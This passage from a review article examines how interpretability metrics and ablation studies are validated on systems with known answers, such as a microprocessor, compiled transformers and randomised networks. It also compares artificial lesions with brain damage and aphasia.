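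Chien and colleagues had expected integrators to matter most late in a sentence, where more context has accumulated, and the result agrees, though the effect is small. The effect sizes reflect variation across 100 passages of text, but not how much the damage varies between random sets of units, which Huang's audit of GPT-2 small measured with 1,000 draws.

The ablations support the distinction between integrators and controllers better than they support timescale as a measure of importance. Integrators had the longest timescales in the network, yet removing them did less overall damage than removing random units. Controllers were set apart by their wiring. Units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections in this network (a correlation of 0.31), but not in a smaller LSTM (−0.05) or in a gated recurrent unit, a related type of network (−0.10). Chien and colleagues did not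 report the correlation between timescale and ablation damage across all 635 units, which would test the metric itself.

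## Which metrics pass when the right answer is known?

Ablation can show that a metric picks out parts a network needs, but in a trained language model nobody knows independently what those parts do. Researchers can instead apply the metric to a system they already understand and compare the result with the known answer. The same approach can test ablation itself.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

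Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its overall design down to its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three Atari games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

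Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Of the other transistors, 200 each stopped two games when disabled, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. No part of the chip is specialised for any game, but by the usual reasoning some of the 186 would count as "Donkey Kong transistors". If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two lesions form a double dissociation. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if its start-up needs an operation that the lesion has broken. If a fourth game needed the same operation, the transistor would no longer look specific to one game.

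The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed under this kind of damage, but this doesn't establish what a transistor is for. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because each game combines many operations.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which is more like fixing a unit at its maximum than removing it and can put the rest of the chip in an off-distribution state. They also measured damage only by whether the game started, so they could not detect a game that started but ran incorrectly.

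Metrics based on recorded activity had mixed results on the chip. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting brightness. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which are small internal stores, influence the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

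Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components. One component followed the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. These matches are real, but Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable result. They also judged that finding the clock reveals little about how the chip processes information.

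### Valid and broken explanations

It is hard to score how well a chip has been understood. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that gives numerical results. The benchmark contains ten systems with accepted explanations, including the MOS 6502 chip, a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, and a small transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a program that ranks numbers.

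Each explanation consists of a simpler model and a map that translates the detailed system's states into the model's terms. For a transistor circuit, for example, the map turns voltages into the 0s and 1s of a logic diagram. Méloux and colleagues also prepared broken versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions under which the explanation should hold. A good metric should give almost no error for a valid explanation and a clearly higher error for a broken one.

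They tested more than thirty metrics from four families:

| Family | What the explanation has to match |
|---|---|
| Observational | The system's outputs on ordinary inputs |
| Functional | How the outputs change when the inputs change |
| Information-theoretic and representational | The information in the system's internal states |
| Causal | The results of interventions inside the system |

Only causal metrics reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics assigned high error even to valid explanations, and many metrics could score only some of the systems.

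One of their test cases shows why the other families struggle. A system doubles its input x to get m, then adds 3 to get z. A broken explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart. A probe doesn't help either, because it can calculate 3x exactly from 2x. But if a researcher sets m to 12, the system outputs 15 and the broken explanation predicts 11.

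Some causal metrics failed too. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the system and the explanation give the same output after m in each is replaced with its value from a run on a different input. In this case the outputs always agree. Copying from a run with x = 5 sets m to 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, and both then output 13. This metric caught only two of six broken explanations that Méloux and colleagues designed to be hard to detect.

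### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Méloux and colleagues propose a new metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which measures how far an explanation's predictions differ from what the system does under matching interventions:

CAE = average over interventions of D(E(ν), τ(M(μ)))

E(ν) is the explanation's prediction after an intervention ν on its own variables. M(μ) is the system's state after a matching intervention μ, and τ translates that state into the explanation's terms. D is the distance between the two results. In the example above, setting m to 0, 6 and 12 makes the system output 3, 9 and 15, while the broken explanation predicts 3, 7 and 11. If D is the difference in z, the errors are 0, 2 and 4, so the CAE over these three interventions is 2, compared with 0 for the correct explanation.

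An explanation of a large system usually leaves out many of its parts, which implies that they don't matter. CAE tests this by also replacing the activity of the omitted parts with random values. If the explanation is right, the outcome shouldn't change, so any change counts as an error.

In one test case, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if two omitted variables, a and b, differ. Normally a and b are both 0, so the output depends only on m. Versions of CAE that did not vary a and b consistently missed their effect, which resembles a dormant backup path in a neural network. In another case, an omitted variable, the food supply, affected the number of prey. The error was near zero when the researchers did not vary the food supply and near one when they did.

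CAE detected all six of the designed failures, but these cases favour it. Each broken explanation either matched the system's normal behaviour or failed only under particular interventions, so metrics that never intervene had little chance of detecting the failures. Méloux and colleagues also based the benchmark's pass marks (at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for broken ones) on the scores they had observed. In eight of the ten systems, the explanation left nothing out, so the test of omitted parts had nothing to disturb. The evidence for that test therefore comes mainly from the cases designed to need it, though they show that an omitted part can matter even when normal operation shows no sign of it.

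Disturbing omitted parts can also make a valid explanation look worse. In one case, the broken explanation was wrong only about a state that the system never reaches from its normal inputs. Random values in the omitted parts sometimes pushed the system towards that state, which raised the valid explanation's error and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one. Whether an explanation with only this kind of error should count as broken is debatable.

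CAE cannot directly validate a selectivity or modularity score, because neither specifies what a part computes. Méloux and colleagues tested neither such scores nor measures of synergy. A researcher could still use their systems for this, but would first have to state what a high score implies, for example that a group of parts performs its own subtask, and then check this against the known design.

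### Similar representations

For metrics that compare whole representations, researchers can create a known answer by changing a representation themselves. The most widely used of these metrics is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version can be written as

CKA(A, B) = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B))

S(A, B) is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in layer A and every unit in layer B. Covariance measures how strongly two units' activities rise and fall together, and is larger when their activities vary more. CKA ranges from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for layers that match apart from rotation and scale.

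Squaring makes CKA depend mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose activity in layer A varies in two independent directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and a researcher deletes the second to produce layer B. Then S(A, A) is 10² + 1² = 101, while S(B, B) and S(A, B) are both 100, so CKA is 100/√10,100 = 0.995. The deletion removes 9% of the layer's variance, possibly including information it needs, but lowers CKA by only 0.5% of its range. The squared orthogonal Procrustes distance between A and B is 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 2, or about 4.7% of its range.

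In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer (its independent directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only once 97% of the components were gone, when a probe's accuracy at judging sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%. The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% (accuracy 70%), and a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) at about 55% (accuracy 75%).

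Weighted CCA did worse on a second test, based on the assumption that models differing only in their random seed have similar representations. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first model. CKA did better, giving the two seventh layers a higher similarity than layers 7 and 4 of the same model. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

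The assumption behind the second test is not entirely correct, because changing the seed can change a model's behaviour. In one set of 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured how well each distance predicted differences in behaviour. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

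| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
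| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but it averaged only slightly higher than the others over all the language tests (0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for weighted CCA). All three measures were poor at predicting how models from different pretraining runs would handle unfamiliar inputs. The first two rows rely on probes, so they show that the distances track the information in a layer, not whether the model uses it.

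CKA similarity between language models has since been found to predict how they behave when they work together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 models work in 276 pairs, including each model with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar, according to a statistical model fitted to the results. More similar pairs also produced less novel stories and poems, though the effect was not significant in every task. The associations remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in model size and performance.

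This shows that CKA is related to something outside the representations, but not that similar representations cause cooperation, since nobody altered the representations. The scores also depended on which texts the models read. Models from the same family were generally more alike, but the lowest score, 0.106, was for two Gemma 3 models of different sizes. CKA's dependence on a few highly variable directions could explain this, but that would need testing.

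### Networks that have learned nothing

The right answer is also known for an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomised copies into a statistical test. The researcher calculates a p-value with the formula from Huang's audit of GPT-2 small, using randomised networks in place of random sets of heads.

Probes trained on any layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than 20 randomised copies of the model, although the gap tended to widen in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, still did significantly better than the copies in the middle layers, but with much smaller effects. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05 and would not be significant after any standard correction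 for testing several layers.

The randomised copies do well because their random weights still pass on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn for itself that "awful" usually appears in bad reviews. A higher probe score on the trained network than on a randomised copy therefore shows that training added something to what the architecture passes on anyway.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one concept. To test this, they have a language model describe when a latent is active, then measure how well the description identifies the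 words that activate it.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. For the largest model, descriptions of latents scored about as well in the randomised versions as in the trained one. The score fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so it could detect consistent responses to words, but not whether the network had learned anything.

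A simple mathematical argument suggests why. If an input x combines a few active concepts z through a matrix D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the concepts' directions but not which ones are active, so a sparse autoencoder may still find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activity look sparser than it was. They left open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

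One other measure, the entropy of a latent's activity across different words, did separate the trained and randomised models. Entropy is zero if the latent responds to only one word and rises as its activity spreads over more. In the trained model, it increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract ideas, while in the randomised models it stayed lower. But entropy was also high when every word had a new random code, so it is only informative for latents that also have accurate descriptions.

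How researchers randomise the network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones resembled the trained model more than a network at the start of training did, which makes them a stricter control. The finding that the synergistic core is absent before training, for example, relies on the less strict control.

An untrained network cannot replace ablation tests, because it has no abilities to damage. Heap and colleagues had this problem with a standard measure of how much of a model's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activity. The randomised models predicted text very badly with or without the replacement, so the measure was meaningless for those models.

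### From small systems to large models

A metric that fails on a simple, well-understood system needs a defense before anyone relies on it in a larger one. Jonas and Kording make this argument about the brain, but warn that brains and processors differ in many ways. One difference especially relevant to lesions is that the chip has little of the redundancy and self-repair that complicate ablation tests in language models, since 44% of its transistors each stopped every game when disabled individually. A method that worked on the chip could therefore still fail in a language model.

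A metric that works on a small network may also fail on a larger one. Earlier researchers found that scores for descriptions of latents distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. The kind of data may matter too, since researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on chess models found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

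The number of tests needed to check an explanation need not grow with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that ranked lists of 2 to 15 numbers, and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the error became rarer. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of a thousand, about 3,000 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, whatever the size of the model.

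In a large model, the harder problem is finding the explanation and the map, both of which researchers built by hand for the benchmark from systems they already understood. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated map can make a poor explanation pass, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can find explanations even in random networks. Causal metrics therefore also need the comparison with randomised networks. The circuit tests by Shi and colleagues suggested that learned mechanisms may also be less tidy than compiled ones.

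One compromise is to plant a known mechanism in a large trained model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways, and check whether a metric finds the planted part among millions of learned ones. But a planted mechanism may be easier to isolate than one that developed along with the rest of the network, so a metric should also have to find planted mechanisms that share units with the model's existing abilities.

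## How do artificial lesions differ from brain damage?

Psychologists damaged neural networks to imitate patients with brain damage long before anyone ablated a large language model. An artificial lesion can reproduce a patient's errors quite closely without resembling the injury that caused them.

### A network that misreads words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, sometimes misread a word as one with a related meaning, such as "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "while" as "white". Most earlier explanations of this combination assumed damage in several places. In 1991, Hinton and Shallice produced both kinds of error with single lesions to a neural network. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the experiment and tests how far its results generalise.

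The network converted the letters of 40 short words into their meanings. Its 28 letter units fed 40 hidden units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A loop of 60 clean-up units then refined the result, as in the later network for concrete and abstract words. Hinton and Shallice damaged the network by removing units or connections at random, or by adding noise to the weights. They counted its output as a word only if the features were close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's meaning. Otherwise, they recorded no answer.

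If the network saw "cat", the answer "cot" was a visual error, "dog" a semantic error, "rat" a mixed error and "mug" an unrelated one. Lesions almost everywhere in the network made visual, semantic and mixed errors more common, relative to unrelated ones, than random answers would have. Mixed errors needed a further check, because a visual error can be similar in meaning by chance. If visual and semantic errors arose independently, then

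expected mixed errors = V × s/(1 − s) + S × v/(1 − v)

V and S are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors. Of all word pairs, a share v = 0.36 looked similar and a share s = 0.18 had similar meanings. For example, with 40 visual and 30 semantic errors, the formula predicts about 26 mixed errors. The network made more mixed errors than predicted after all but one type of lesion.

Hinton and Shallice's explanation depends on the clean-up loop. Because "cat" and "cot" share letters, the network first produces similar patterns of features for both, and the loop then separates them. Each known meaning has a basin of attraction, the region of patterns from which the network settles on that meaning. Damage moves the boundaries between basins, so "cat" can end up in the basin of a word that looks similar or has a similar meaning. Plaut and Shallice found the same mixture of errors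 in networks with several other designs, provided a working clean-up process remained downstream of the damage.

Scientific American's *Simulating Brain Damage* (1993) called the damaged network's behaviour "strikingly similar" to that of patients, but one of its results suggests caution about such similarities. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the features, the network got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% in any other category. A patient with this profile might seem to have a separate store for food words. Yet the same lesion had no such effect in a second copy of the network trained from different random starting weights.

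### Five forms of damage

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys network models of patients and identifies five common forms of damage. "Connectionist" is an older term for neural network models of the mind.

| Form of damage | What the researcher does | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Severed connections | Sets each weight to zero with probability q | q |
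| Noisy weights | Adds a random number to each weight once, before testing | The variance of the noise |
| Removed units | Cuts all of a unit's outgoing connections with probability q | q |
| Noisy activity | Adds a new random number to each unit's activation at every step | The variance of the noise |
| Scaled weights | Multiplies every weight by the same factor s, between 0 and 1 | s |

These forms can have different effects on a single unit. Suppose a unit receives two activations of 1, one through a weight of 3 and the other through a weight of −1, so its total input is 2. Scaling both weights by 0.5 halves the total to 1. Severing the positive connection lowers it to −1, while severing the negative one raises it to 3. Scaling gives the same result every time, but the other four forms are random, so researchers have to repeat them many times at each level of severity.

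Noise in the weights also stays the same from one trial to the next, unlike noise in the activity. Guest and colleagues suggest that noisy weights are therefore a better model of patients who tend to give the same response, right or wrong, each time they see the same item.

Most modellers nevertheless use one form of damage and assume that the choice doesn't matter. Early comparisons supported this assumption. For example, Bullinaria and Chater compared five kinds of damage in 1995 and attributed the differences to chance.

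### A model in which the form matters

Semantic dementia and herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, both typically damage the front of the temporal lobes on both sides. People with semantic dementia generally lose knowledge of all kinds of things, while those who have had encephalitis often have more trouble with animals than with artefacts such as tools. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that the two diseases differ in the type of damage rather than its location, and they reproduced both patterns in one network. Severing connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, while adding noise to the weights impaired animals more.

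The network links objects' names, visual features and verbal descriptions through a central hub. Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies on each of two sets of 48 objects. Set A came with published software for the model, and they generated set B from a template in the model's original description. In both sets, animals resemble one another and have little in common with artefacts.

They damaged each copy ten times at each level of severity, gave it an object's visual features and checked the name it produced. They then plotted naming accuracy against severity for animals and for artefacts. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the area between the two curves. Positive values mean the network named artefacts better than animals.

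| Form of damage | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Severed connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noisy weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removed units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaled weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

Networks trained on set A reproduced the original result. With set B, severing connections impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals. This is the opposite of the usual pattern after encephalitis and resembles the pattern in a less common group of patients whose damage typically lies further back in the left temporal lobe. The effect was small but generally recurred across the 20 versions of set B that Guest and colleagues generated, averaging −0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Removing units and scaling weights had less consistent effects, with averages within one standard deviation of zero.

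Guest and colleagues traced the difference to the number of features. Birds and mammals have about 42 features each in set A and 36 in set B, while artefacts have about 25 in both. When they tested a version of set B in which the animals had about as many features as in set A, the network behaved as it had with set A. They concluded that having many features and resembling other items have opposite effects on how well knowledge of an item survives when connections are cut. The model reproduces the even loss seen in semantic dementia only when these effects balance.

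Lambon Ralph and colleagues explained their result by saying that severed connections "dim" the network's representations, while noise distorts them. But 43% to 54% of the weights in each layer were positive, so severing connections at random removes inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling the weights down is closer to dimming, yet it did not impair animals and artefacts equally with either set.

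### A model in which it hardly matters

The second model Guest and colleagues tested, by Botvinick and Plaut, chooses one action at a time to make coffee in 37 steps or tea in 20. Its context units hold a copy of its previous internal state, which lets it keep track of its progress. Botvinick and Plaut had added noise to these units to imitate action disorganisation syndrome, in which people with brain damage omit, repeat or add steps in everyday tasks. Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of the network and applied all five forms of damage.

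Four of the lesioning methods had essentially the same effects. Mild damage caused errors mainly at the boundaries between subtasks, such as adding sugar and adding cream, while severe damage disrupted the actions within a subtask. Scaling the weights, by contrast, caused no errors until the factor fell below 0.88 for coffee or 0.49 for tea, after which the network omitted whole subtasks.

The kind of error depended more on the task than on the damage. Mildly damaged networks tended to omit subtasks when making coffee and to insert extra ones when making tea. Making tea is much like making coffee without the cream, so a network leaves out the cream if it switches from coffee to tea partway through, and adds it if it switches from tea to coffee. The network had learned only these two long tasks. Guest and colleagues expect insertions to dominate if it learned more, whereas some patients with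 frontal damage omit steps particularly often. The original match between model and patients may therefore also depend on the training examples.

### Why severed connections do not stand for white matter

The brain's white matter consists largely of fibres that connect regions, while its grey matter contains most of the cell bodies. Ueno and colleagues simulated white matter damage in a language model by severing connections, and grey matter damage by adding noise to the weights.

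Guest and colleagues found no support for this analogy. In the semantic model, severing connections caused either an even loss or a greater loss for artefacts, depending on the training items. A match with semantic dementia therefore does not show that the disease acts like severed connections. In the action model, four forms of damage produced the same errors, so the success of one is not evidence against the other three. The forms also overlap, because removing a unit is the same as severing all its outgoing connections.

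These results come from two small models. Guest and colleagues do not dispute the original semantic result, but they did not use the exact training set behind it. A particular form of damage to a model could still turn out to represent a particular brain injury. It would be good evidence for this if that form reproduced the injury's effects in models of several abilities and other forms did not. Lambon Ralph has since helped to develop a different explanation of the two diseases, in which they damage different pathways and patients then relearn selectively.

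### What happens in an injured brain

Brain lesions do not follow functional boundaries. In a stroke, disrupted blood flow creates the lesion, so its shape depends on which tissue loses its supply (*Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, 2022). Other lesions depend on the course of a disease or accident. In *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions*, Noonan, Geddes and colleagues (2022) studied 13 people with damage to one of two frontal regions. The damage followed strokes in seven people, the removal of slow-growing tumours in five and a fast-growing tumour in one. Traumatic injuries often affect several places at once, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* (2025).

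The distribution of damage can matter more than its extent. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic, while equally extensive damage to one side has little or no effect. They reproduced this difference in a neural network. Removing the same number of units at random would not imitate either kind of damage.

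Brain lesions also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Noonan and colleagues defined their two patient groups by regions on the brain's surface, but in each group the area where all the patients' lesions overlapped was in white matter. The deficits could come from the loss of the region itself or from lost connections between other regions. *Case report* (2023), a study of one person with frontal damage, cites overwhelming evidence that local injuries disconnect distant areas. Removing an attention head from a transformer does not cut connections between other components, because the residual stream still carries their outputs past it.

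After a brain injury, intact regions far from the damage can stop working normally. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in the early twentieth century. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (2025) defines it as reduced activity, blood flow or metabolism in regions connected to the damaged one. The most common form affects the half of the cerebellum opposite the lesion. Estimates of how often diaschisis occurs vary widely, partly because studies use different definitions and examine patients at different times.

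The changes that brain damage causes outside the lesion include both decreases and increases. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (2025) cites evidence of lower blood flow and metabolism in both hemispheres. *Functional Consequences of the Disturbances in the GABA-Mediated Inhibition* (2011) describes abnormally high activity in the hemisphere opposite the lesion. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) warns against treating the different forms of diaschisis (remote effects of a lesion) as one mechanism.

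Like brain damage, an ablation has remote effects, including self-repair. But in diaschisis, brain damage can change how excitable distant tissue is, so the tissue may respond differently to the same input. After an ablation, every remaining unit still computes the same function, so its activity changes only if its input does. In a network without feedback, the layers before the ablated part do not change.

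The effects of brain damage also change over time. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* (2025) recounts von Monakow's view that after less severe injuries, function returns passively as diaschisis wears off, and that this works better in younger people. But diaschisis also occurs at chronic stages of stroke. Noonan and colleagues' patients had had their lesions for one to ten years, with a median of five. Two people with identical lesions could therefore perform differently because researchers tested them at different times after injury.

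Researchers can estimate what a lesion disconnects by laying its outline over a map of a healthy brain's connections. This resembles ablating part of an intact network. Noonan and colleagues cite research in which this method predicted patients' behaviour less accurately than did connections measured in the patients themselves. They also note that researchers rarely test predictions from simulated lesions against real patients.

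Finally, the injured brain relearns. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words, then retrained it. They were testing whether recovery helps to explain surface dyslexia, in which patients have particular trouble with rare, irregularly spelled words. If so, the pattern that clinicians see results partly from relearning, and a network tested right after damage is the wrong comparison.

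A person can also keep an ability without relearning it if the brain already had another way to do the task. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, call this degeneracy and give the example of lifting a cup with either hand. A patient who performs normally years after an injury may therefore have already had an alternative, recovered from diaschisis, or relearned the task.

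### Retraining a damaged network

An ordinary ablation avoids these complications. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a network that guided a robot moving a metal loop along a wire. They divided one layer into ten groups of units and ablated one group at a time, restoring it before ablating the next. Nobody can do this with a patient, because a brain lesion is permanent and researchers seldom have measurements from before the injury.

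They concluded that the network had localised functions "in the same way as the human brain", because removing a group of units shifted the robot's movements in one direction whatever the image. The shift may have been in one direction partly because units of this type never have negative activations, so removing one can push each output it feeds in only one direction.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a damaged network could relearn. They used VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, and chose the two layers where damage had lowered accuracy most. They removed 25% of the filters in one of these layers, froze all the earlier layers and continued training the rest. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within one percentage point of its original level. In one of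 the two layers, the initial loss of accuracy had varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but this made little difference to the recovery.

Meyes and colleagues then alternated damage and retraining in a single network. Each time, they drew 25% of the layer's filters at random, including some already removed, so two rounds would remove about 44% of the filters rather than 50%. The network never exceeded its original accuracy, but it recovered to within four points of it even when about 80% of the filters were gone.

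The layers that mattered most right after damage were therefore largely replaceable. But the experiment only partly models a patient's recovery. One pass through ImageNet's training set involves 1.2 million correctly labelled images, and the training method adjusts every unfrozen weight according to its effect on the error. The experiment also didn't model damage to passing fibres or recovery from diaschisis.

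### Testing a metric or modelling a patient

Most of these differences do not matter when a researcher tests whether a metric describes a trained network. If the metric implies that certain units are important, the right test is to remove those units and nothing else. Cutting passing connections or disturbing distant parts would only make the result harder to interpret. Because ablation is reversible, the researcher can also remove hundreds of matched controls from the same network, which is impossible with patients.

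The form of damage matters when testing metrics. In the semantic model trained on set B, a metric could correctly predict which objects would suffer most from noisy weights but be wrong about severed connections. Guest and colleagues also reversed a lesion result by changing the features of the training items. Researchers who test metrics often repeat their experiments with new random seeds, but they also need to test on networks trained with different datasets.

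If a high score is meant to show that the trained network currently relies on a part, the damage should be measured before any retraining, which would hide the effect. The damage that remains after retraining is the better measure if the score is meant to show that a network cannot perform the task without such a part, or that engineers should keep the part when they prune and retrain a model.

Meyes and colleagues found that removing a unit from small digit classifiers generally did more damage if the distribution of the unit's incoming weights had changed more during training. But they did their retraining experiments only on VGG-19, so it is still unknown whether this change in weights also predicts the damage that remains after retraining.

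Retraining could also help show whether a lesion lowers accuracy by producing off-distribution states. A researcher could freeze the damaged layer and everything before it, then retrain only the later layers. If accuracy returned, the damaged layer's output would still contain the information needed for the task, and the initial drop would have come partly from the later layers not having been trained on the altered activity. Meyes and colleagues' procedure cannot separate this explanation from relearning within the damaged layer, because the surviving filters there could learn too.

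A model of a patient has to meet a higher standard. It should reproduce the location of the injury, include any severed fibres and allow for changes in distant regions. The researcher should also compare it with the patient at the same stage of recovery. Even then, matching the patient's errors is weak evidence for any one account of the injury unless the researcher has also varied the form of damage, the training examples and the network's design.

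The same complications limit how well data from patients can validate a metric. If a measure of brain organisation predicts which injuries cause the worst deficits, it may have identified important regions or just places where many fibres pass through. An ablation experiment on an artificial network cannot show which explanation is true of the brain.

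## Do lesioned language models reproduce aphasia?

Aphasia is a loss of the ability to produce or understand language after a stroke or other brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar but understand language relatively well, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Researchers have recently tried to reproduce both types of aphasia by damaging general-purpose language models, which were not built to model patients. If damage to certain parts of a model reliably produced one type and not the other, those parts would probably be specialised for grammar or for meaning.

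Aphasia types are coarse labels, and two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) argue that the types are not natural kinds and that researchers should compare models with patients symptom by symptom.

### Experts for grammar and experts for meaning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, lesioned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. They damaged one expert at a time by overwriting its weights with random numbers, tested the model and restored the expert. In the grammar test, the model had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability, and the intact model did so 75.4% of the time. In the meaning test, the model rated how similar two sentences were, and its ratings correlated with people's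 at 0.569.

They then ranked the experts by how much damaging each one lowered a test score, and damaged the highest-ranked ones together, leaving out four that were among the 15 most important for both tests. Damaging the top 10% of the experts that affected grammar, about 100, lowered accuracy to 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Damaging the top 20% of those that affected meaning, about 110, lowered the correlation to 0.089.

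The damaged models' answers somewhat resembled patients' speech. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with grammar damage wrote "classic" five times in a row, while a patient with Broca's aphasia said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with meaning damage wrote "the process of a process", and a patient with Wernicke's aphasia said "she gets breasted food".

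But the two groups of experts were hardly separate. Of the model's 1,024 experts, 1,020 lowered the grammar score when damaged and 551 lowered the meaning score, so at least 547 affected both. Wang, Sun and colleagues also report each combined lesion's effect only on the test they used to choose its experts, so they did not show a double dissociation. They did not damage random sets of 100 experts either, which might have produced similar answers.

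### Retraining as rehabilitation

Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested whether the damaged models could recover. They froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday conversations, as an analogue of speech therapy. Grammar accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, which recovered 44% of the loss. The correlation on the meaning test rose from 0.089 to 0.210, which recovered 25% of the loss.

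The researchers got much higher scores by retraining the models on 70% of the items from the relevant test and using the rest to measure recovery. Grammar accuracy reached 98.9% and the correlation reached 0.619, both above the intact model's scores. A damaged model that outperforms the intact one has probably learned how to do the test, in addition to any ability it recovered. To separate these two effects, the researchers would have to give the intact model the same training.

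### Parts chosen from patients' speech

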